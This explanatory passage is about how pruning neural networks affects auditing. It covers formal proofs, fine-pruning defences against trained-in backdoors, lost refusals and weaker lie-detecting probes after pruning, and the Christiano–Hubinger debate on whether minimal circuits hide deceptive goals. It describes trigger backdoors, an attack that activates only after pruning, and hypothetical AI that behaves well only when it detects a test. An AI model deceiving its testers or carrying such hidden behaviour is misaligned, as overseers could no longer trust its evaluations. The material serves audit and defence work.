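The second proof relies on the fact that a model with this architecture must be right on an input if it is right on certain simplified versions of it, which contain at most three different numbers. The third proof avoids checking all combinations of three numbers by treating parts of the model separately and assuming the worst about whatever the explanation leaves out, which Gross and colleagues call pessimal ablation.

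A proof can therefore also test an explanation. Among proofs of similar length, the bounds were tighter for models whose attention matrix was closer to the simple pattern the explanation assumed. An explanation is less likely to pass this test by luck than the circuit tests in the previous section, because a favourable choice of what to switch off can't improve the result.

The main obstacle was small errors with no known structure. The explanation approximates the attention matrix well, but this matrix is a product of several others. When the researchers approximated each factor separately, they had to assume that the errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the true error, so the proof guaranteed nothing useful about accuracy. The same problem would arise with the 10,000 slightly noisy circuits in the earlier example, because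 without information about how the noise combines, a proof has to allow for it to add up to 100.

Removing unused parts might therefore help with compact proofs too. In these models, deleting the part of attention that depends on the order of the numbers left accuracy almost unchanged, at 99.93%. A proof about the original model still has to bound that part, while a proof about the reduced model could ignore it. But this wouldn't help with errors in the parts the model needs.

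Later work extended the approach to other small tasks. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) gives a proof of how a feedforward layer carries out its part of modular addition, which earlier explanations had left open. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reports that more detailed explanations again gave better bounds. It also describes an attempt to build proofs from crosscoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but share features across layers.

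### What the proofs leave out

A proof about a pruned network doesn't cover the original. In the earlier example, the single neuron relu(x + 1) replaced a six-neuron network. A verifier could correctly prove that this neuron never outputs more than 3.5 on inputs from 0 to 2, yet the original network outputs 4 at x = 2. To transfer the proof, someone would have to bound the difference between the two networks over the whole input range, which is another verification problem. The simplest solution is to deploy the pruned network.

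Counterexamples transfer from a pruned network to the original more easily than proofs do, because they can be checked by running the original on them. *Optimization over Trained (and Sparse) Neural Networks* (2025) searches for adversarial inputs on a pruned copy and tests them on the original. For most problems this was faster than searching the original, even when the copy was a poor classifier. If the search finds nothing, however, the original may still have adversarial inputs.

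The proved properties are also narrow. The 94.3% in the digit experiment refers to small changes to particular test images and doesn't cover new images. The 95.3% in the transformer experiment is an average, so the proof allows errors on almost 800,000 inputs. A robust network can also be useless, since a network that gives the same output for every input is perfectly robust. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) proves that pruning improves certified robustness in networks that control simulated robots, but in its experiments heavy pruning eventually damaged performance.

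Even a correct proof may not describe the running program exactly. Ladner and colleagues note that many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, while real networks round their numbers, which can matter when an output is very close to the limit. A more basic difficulty is that a verifier needs a precise definition of the forbidden outputs, and "a misleading answer" is much harder to define than "any digit other than 7".

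## Does removing unused parts help an audit find hidden behaviour?

Removing unused parts can disable some kinds of hidden behaviour, but it doesn't reveal what the behaviour was, and it can also remove safeguards. Removal can help because a part that is inactive in every test may still become active on an untested input, as relu(x − 5) does in the six-neuron network at x = 6. If a developer deletes that part and deploys the smaller network, the auditor has less to check.

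The clearest example of hidden behaviour is a backdoor, which someone deliberately trains into a network to appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. Ordinary test data don't contain the trigger, so the network passes the test.

### Deleting neurons that are silent on clean data

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, consider a customer who pays someone else to train a network and may get back one with a backdoor. The customer has some clean data but doesn't know the trigger. The researchers reproduced three backdoors from earlier work, in networks that recognised faces, spoken digits and traffic signs. The face network identified anyone wearing a certain pair of sunglasses as one particular person.

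A network that can learn a backdoor and still do its normal task must have capacity to spare. Earlier work had also found that triggers activated neurons that were dormant on clean inputs. The customer can therefore run the network on clean data, record each neuron's average activation, and delete neurons one by one, starting with the least active, until accuracy falls too far. When the researchers did this to the last convolutional layer of each network, the pruning went through roughly three phases:

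1. The first neurons to go were inactive on both clean and triggered inputs, so nothing changed.
2. The next ones were active only on triggered inputs, so the backdoor stopped working while accuracy held up.
3. After that, the method reached neurons that the normal task needed, and accuracy fell.

Removing neurons, with the loss of accuracy limited to about 4%, cut the backdoor's success rate from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs. The sharp drop came only after 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons had been removed, so a cautious customer who stopped at half would have left the backdoors in place.

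Liu and colleagues showed that a backdoor can use the same neurons as the normal task, in which case this defence fails. In a face-recognition network with such a backdoor, pruning disabled the backdoor only after accuracy had fallen below 23%. They therefore followed pruning with a short round of training on clean data, and called the combination fine-pruning. The extra training changes neurons that the backdoor shares with the normal task. It has little effect on dormant neurons, which get no gradient, but pruning has already removed those. The table gives the backdoor's success rate.

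| Network | Neurons the backdoor uses | No defence | Further training only | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | dormant | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Faces | shared | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech | dormant | 77% | 43.5% | 2% |
| Speech | shared | 78% | 52% | 0% |
| Traffic signs | dormant | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Traffic signs | shared | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

Fine-pruning never reduced accuracy on clean data by more than 0.2 points. The results for traffic signs look worse partly because any wrong answer counted as a success for the attacker, while the other two backdoors had to produce a particular wrong answer. The gradient explanation can't be complete, because further training alone removed the face network's backdoor even when that backdoor used dormant neurons.

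The experiments covered only three image-style convolutional networks, and the researchers said they couldn't guarantee that no backdoor would survive their method. Others still propose different rules for choosing which neurons to delete, including *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* (2024), so inactivity on clean data isn't a settled criterion. An attacker can even build a language model that misbehaves only after someone prunes it, according to *Fewer Weights, More Problems* (2025), and an audit of the unpruned model would miss this.

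A more basic problem for an auditor is that fine-pruning removes a backdoor without revealing it. Liu and colleagues could measure the success rates because they knew the triggers. A customer would see only that accuracy on clean data was about the same as before, which would also be true if the network had never had a backdoor or still had one.

### Safeguards can look idle too

The main argument against removal is that a part that is inactive on the auditor's data may be important in rare cases. For example, ordinary text rarely contains dangerous requests that a language model should refuse, so the 128 passages of web text that one-shot pruning methods typically use may not include any. A part that only helps the model refuse such requests would then get a low score, as would a part that only responds to a backdoor's trigger, so the auditor could not tell them apart by their scores.

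Testing on more data helps, but only up to a point. If a neuron fires on a share p of all inputs, the chance that it stays silent on n random inputs is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. At the usual 95% confidence, a neuron that stays silent on a million inputs could therefore still fire on up to three inputs in a million. In a service that handles 100 million requests a day, that would be up to 300 times a day. The calculation assumes that the service's inputs resemble the test inputs, which won't be true if someone is deliberately looking for unusual ones.

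Safety behaviour may be especially vulnerable to pruning because it can depend on a small part of the model. *Addition by Subtraction* (Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, 2026) cites recent findings that removing a small number of neurons can substantially weaken it. The paper's own method gradually removes such neurons during fine-tuning while training the model to behave safely without them. This spreads the behaviour over more of the network, with the aim of making it redundant enough to survive the loss of any few neurons. In tests on four models, the method reduced the success rate of some attacks by up to 90%. A developer who prunes redundant parts of a model may also remove this protection.

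### What happens to refusals?

Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues made the most detailed recent measurements in *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026). They removed between an eighth and a quarter of the layers from four small language models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters, and tested each model on 100 unsafe prompts and 100 harmless ones. The models refused 66% to 97% of the unsafe prompts before pruning and 29% to 51% afterwards.

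Some of this drop may reflect general damage to the models. The pruned models also lost at least 93% of their score on grade-school mathematics, and a nonsense response counts as not refusing. The researchers didn't judge whether the answers to unsafe prompts were harmful.

The effect of further training on refusals depended on the model and the training data. The unpruned Qwen model refused 97% of unsafe prompts but also 51% of harmless ones. When the researchers retrained the pruned model on a mixture that included safety examples, it again refused more than half of the harmless prompts. After retraining on a mixture without safety examples, it refused only 50% of unsafe prompts and 6% of harmless ones.

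A single score can hide this change completely. One common score averages the share of unsafe prompts that the model refuses and the share of harmless prompts that it answers:

- Original Qwen model: (97% + 49%)/2 = 73%
- Pruned model, retrained without safety examples: (50% + 94%)/2 = 72%

An auditor who looked only at the average would conclude that pruning had hardly affected safety, even though the model now answered half of the unsafe prompts instead of 3%. The auditor needs both numbers to decide whether the pruned model is better or worse for a given use.

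The tool used to detect refusals also needs checking. Dhoka and colleagues counted a response as a refusal if its first 300 characters contained one of 27 phrases. Their first version missed refusals with a curly apostrophe, which the Llama model used. After they fixed this, the tool matched a human's judgement on 92% of 240 responses, but it still missed some indirect refusals. If pruning changes only how a model words its refusals, such a tool could make it look as if the model's safety has changed.

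Larger models can lose refusals too. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025) tested Llama-2-7B-Chat with a dynamic method, which chooses what to skip while the model is running. At a pruning ratio of 30%, the model correctly decided whether to refuse 57.5% of the time, and it accepted 35.3% of the prompts it should have refused. When the method protected circuits that the researchers had linked to safety, the figures were 74.1% and 21.6%. Dynamic pruning also makes an audit harder, because the parts in use can differ from one input to the next, so there is no single smaller network to inspect.

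Pruning can also be used to increase refusals. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) reports that removing parts linked to unsafe answers raised the refusal rate on one test set from 55.7% to 93.2%. The model's loss on unsafe prompts followed almost the same course as before pruning, which the paper interprets as evidence that the model still understood them. However, as the Qwen results show, a higher refusal rate is an improvement only if the model still answers harmless requests.

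It is also unclear what such pruning removes. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) describes removing weights linked to harmful output. Afterwards, models that had been through safety training refused more often, while those that hadn't refused less often. When the researchers also disabled the refusal mechanism, harmful output remained lower than before pruning in some models, including Llama-Instruct, but the improvement disappeared in others, including Mistral-Instruct. A model can therefore produce fewer harmful answers because it has lost some ability to produce them or because it refuses more often, and counting harmful answers doesn't distinguish between these causes.

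### Lie detectors work less well after pruning

Pruning can also make a model harder to audit by damaging the signals an auditor relies on. One signal is whether the model internally represents a statement as true or false, which a small classifier called a probe tries to read from the model's activations. Fu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Weights but Not Truth*, tested four kinds of probe on Llama-3.1-8B before and after Wanda removed half its weights. They trained each probe on true and false statements about several topics, such as cities and inventors, and tested it on a topic it hadn't seen. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

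| Probe | Original model | After Wanda | After pruning designed to protect the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 90% | 78% | 81% |
| Contrast-consistent search | 82% | 55% | 60% |
| Difference between average activations | 90% | 75% | 79% |
| Truth and polarity directions | 93% | 86% | 88% |

The third column shows results for the researchers' own method, which removes fewer weights from layers where true and false statements are easy to tell apart and from layers with many unusually important weights. It recovered only a small part of the loss. Their first version, which considered only how easy the statements were to tell apart, did slightly worse than ordinary Wanda. Protecting the layer an auditor plans to read is therefore not enough, probably because that layer depends on the ones before it.

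Fu and colleagues trained new probes on the pruned model, so outdated probes don't explain the drop. An auditor who kept the old probe might see a larger one. The size of the drop also depended heavily on the type of probe. Contrast-consistent search, which learns without labels, became little better than guessing, while the strongest probe lost only about eight points. Pruning also made the model worse, raising its perplexity from 8.3 to 12.0, but a developer might well accept that to remove half the weights.

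These figures measure how well someone can detect a false statement, not how often the model makes one. Fu and colleagues report that the pruned model's own answers were slightly more truthful when they replaced half of the web text normally used for pruning with expanded answers from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The same change didn't consistently improve the probes. Bias, toxicity and fairness need separate tests, because a refusal rate or a truth probe wouldn't reveal a change in any of them. Fu and colleagues point to two 2024 studies that examined these issues in compressed models.

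### An intact circuit that gives the wrong answer

After pruning, an auditor who has traced a circuit in the original model might hope to check only that the circuit survived. Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) tested this in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, with the 26-head circuit that GPT-2 small uses to choose between "Mary" and "John". They made twelve pruned versions of the model by removing either attention heads or feedforward neurons, chosen by the size of their weights or at random. The table gives results for some of these versions on 300 sentences, along with perplexity on simple stories.

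| Removed | Right name preferred | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.8% | 11.5 |
| 30% of heads, by size | 51.4% | 23.4 |
| 30% of heads, at random | 36.4% | 140.1 |
| 30% of neurons, by size | 17.7% | 74.6 |
| 30% of neurons, at random | 35.6% | 102.1 |
| 70% of neurons, by size | 42.2% | 18,934 |

The model was right 17.7% of the time, whereas guessing between the two names would give 50%, so it consistently preferred the wrong name. All 26 heads were still in place, and the name movers, the heads that copy a name to the output, still copied whichever name they attended to. But one of them now gave 65% of its attention to the repeated name and 5% to the right one. The researchers attribute this to the loss of neurons that had supplied information the heads used to tell the names apart. Removing more neurons brought accuracy back towards 50%, because the remaining signal became too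 weak to favour either name.

This is good evidence that a circuit can lose its function even when its parts survive. Someone who checked only that the heads were present, or that their weights were unchanged, would have wrongly concluded that the circuit still worked.

The study is less convincing on its other main claim, that ordinary measures can miss this kind of failure. The model without 30% of its neurons did worse on names than the one without a random 30% of its heads, despite having better perplexity. But its perplexity had still risen more than sixfold, and it chose correctly between two names only 17.7% of the time, so the damage was obvious. None of the twelve versions had a reversed circuit and nearly unchanged ordinary scores, which would be the dangerous case.

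The experiment used one small model and one random seed, with no retraining after pruning. GPT-2 also has no safety training, so the results don't show that pruning can reverse a safeguard. The paper is also inconsistent about which neurons were removed. According to its method description, they were the neurons with the smallest incoming weights, but its discussion attributes the results to the loss of those with the largest. If the neurons with the smallest weights were removed, then neurons that a developer might delete first can be essential to a circuit. If those with the largest were removed, the experiment is much less relevant to normal pruning.

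The comparison with random removal has a further weakness. Random selection took an equal share from every layer, but selection by size was made across the whole model, so it may have removed a much larger share of some layers than of others.

Faumi and Sumanathilaka repeated the test on a second task, in which GPT-2 has to complete a sentence with a later year than the one given. Removing 30% of its neurons, chosen by size, lowered its score from 94.0% to 0.2%. This is less surprising, because the task depends mostly on the feedforward layers. But it suggests that the damage from a given kind of pruning depends on which parts a circuit uses, and an auditor usually won't know this for every behaviour of interest.

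### Would the smallest possible network be free of hidden goals?

Real pruning methods are imperfect, but in 2018 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano posed a theoretical version of the question of what a perfect one would achieve. In *Open question*, he considered Boolean circuits, which are fixed arrangements of logic gates rather than parts of a trained network. He asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could be a "daemon", a system that pursues its own goal and solves the problem only because that serves the goal. Such a system might make good predictions during training and stop doing so when conditions changed.

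Christiano suspected that the smallest circuit couldn't be like this. If a system works out whether it should predict well and always concludes during training that it should, a smaller circuit could leave out that reasoning and just predict. Similarly, if a circuit gives good answers when it detects a test and bad ones otherwise, deleting the detector and the part that produces the bad answers would leave a smaller circuit with the same test results.

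The argument depends on measuring size in gates. A circuit needs gates for every step it computes, so extra reasoning makes it larger. But a short program can run a very long computation, so the shortest program for a difficult task might be a simple goal and a powerful search for ways to achieve it. Christiano thinks a preference for short programs leads to daemons in the limit.

Complexity penalties differ in the same way. In a simple feedforward network, each nonzero weight adds one multiplication per input, so an L0 penalty roughly penalises computation. A penalty on description length is closer to a preference for short programs. If Christiano's intuition were right, the L0 penalty would protect better against hidden goals. The difference is less clear in a language model, because it reuses the same weights for every token.

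Christiano offered no proof and named two obstacles. Nobody had a precise definition of a daemon, and a daemon's computation could be so scrambled that no efficient method could turn it into the smaller circuit. Someone pointed out in reply that the claim only requires the smaller circuit to exist, but a developer who wants to deploy that circuit still has to find it.

Other replies gave reasons to think that a small circuit could pursue the wrong goals:

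- Evolution favoured reproduction, but people pursue food and friendship for their own sake. Working out every action from the aim of reproducing would take more computation. The smallest circuit might likewise pursue useful intermediate goals, and go on pursuing them where they no longer help. Christiano agreed, and limited his argument to systems that do the task only as a means to something else.
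- If the task is to predict an opponent who plays honestly now and will cheat later, the smallest accurate predictor may have to contain a model of that opponent. Christiano answered that a proof would need to exclude tasks that already involve such an agent.
- Suppose a circuit has to predict what a person would say after a given number of steps of thought. It may take fewer gates to run the maximum number of steps every time than to include a selector that picks the right one. The simulated person could then use the extra steps to answer differently outside the training data. Here, minimising size removes a restriction that was useful.

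Evan Hubinger gave a broader counterargument in 2019. It makes two assumptions. For some set of tasks, the smallest circuit that reaches a required average score works by learning, meaning that it searches for a good policy (a rule for choosing actions) for the task at hand and then runs it. And on at least one of those tasks, the policy it finds is deceptive. Hubinger then combines all N tasks into one, which begins by picking a task at random. A circuit's expected score on the combined task is

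V(combined) = (1/N) · (V₁ + V₂ + … + V_N)

where V₁ to V_N are its scores on the separate tasks. This is the same average as before, so the smallest circuit that reaches the required score is also the same, and it is still deceptive on one of the tasks. The circuit as a whole is as small as possible, but this doesn't make the policies it finds small, because the cheapest search need not find the cheapest policy.

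The derivation is simple, so its conclusion depends almost entirely on the two assumptions. One commenter noted that the same derivation would work equally well for any property other than deception. Another asked why the smallest circuit would learn its policies instead of just containing them. If minimising size removes unnecessary deception, it should also remove unnecessary search.

Hubinger answered that, with enough tasks, learning takes fewer gates than storing a policy for each one. For example, if each stored policy takes 1,000 gates and a general learning procedure takes a million, learning takes fewer gates when there are more than 1,000 tasks. A later analysis suggested that a penalty on computation might also constrain the inner search, because training adjusts the whole system at once. Hubinger noted that his example doesn't carry over directly to real machine-learning systems.

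A later comment on Christiano's post calls the counterargument "reasonably convincing". It says there is some hope of making the inner search obey the same restrictions as the outer one, but that it is totally unclear whether this would work.

Even the optimistic view would be of little use for a pruned language model, because pruning doesn't find the smallest network and relies on a limited sample of inputs to determine which parts are necessary. Language models also learn from examples in their prompts, which makes Hubinger's first assumption more plausible but doesn't show that the smallest circuit would work that way. A small network may still be easier to examine, but an auditor shouldn't treat its size as evidence that it has no hidden goals.

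### What an auditor should do

An auditor should examine the model that the developer will deploy, after all pruning and retraining. If someone later prunes or retrains the model, the auditor should repeat the audit, including any formal proofs. Pruning can change refusals, circuits and the signals that probes read, and retraining the Qwen model restored or weakened its refusals depending on the data.

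When repeating the audit after pruning, the auditor should train new probes on the pruned model, check by hand that the refusal counter still detects refusals, and report results for unsafe and harmless prompts separately. The tests should include behaviour that is rarely needed.

Developers should also record the data on which they judged each part idle, the tolerance they used, the other parts that were in place and any later adjustment of the weights. If the data contained only English web text, for example, anyone who later used the model in another language could see from the record that the removed parts had never been tested in that language. Including requests that the model should refuse in the pruning data would make a safeguard less likely to look idle.

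Keeping the original model as well could help an auditor find hidden behaviour, because the auditor can compare its outputs with those of the pruned model. If the two disagree strongly on an input, the removed parts affected the original model's output on that input. Ordinary inputs are unlikely to contain a secret trigger, so the auditor would have to search for inputs that activate the removed neurons. Liu and colleagues didn't test such a search, and it wouldn't find a backdoor that uses only the neurons that remain.
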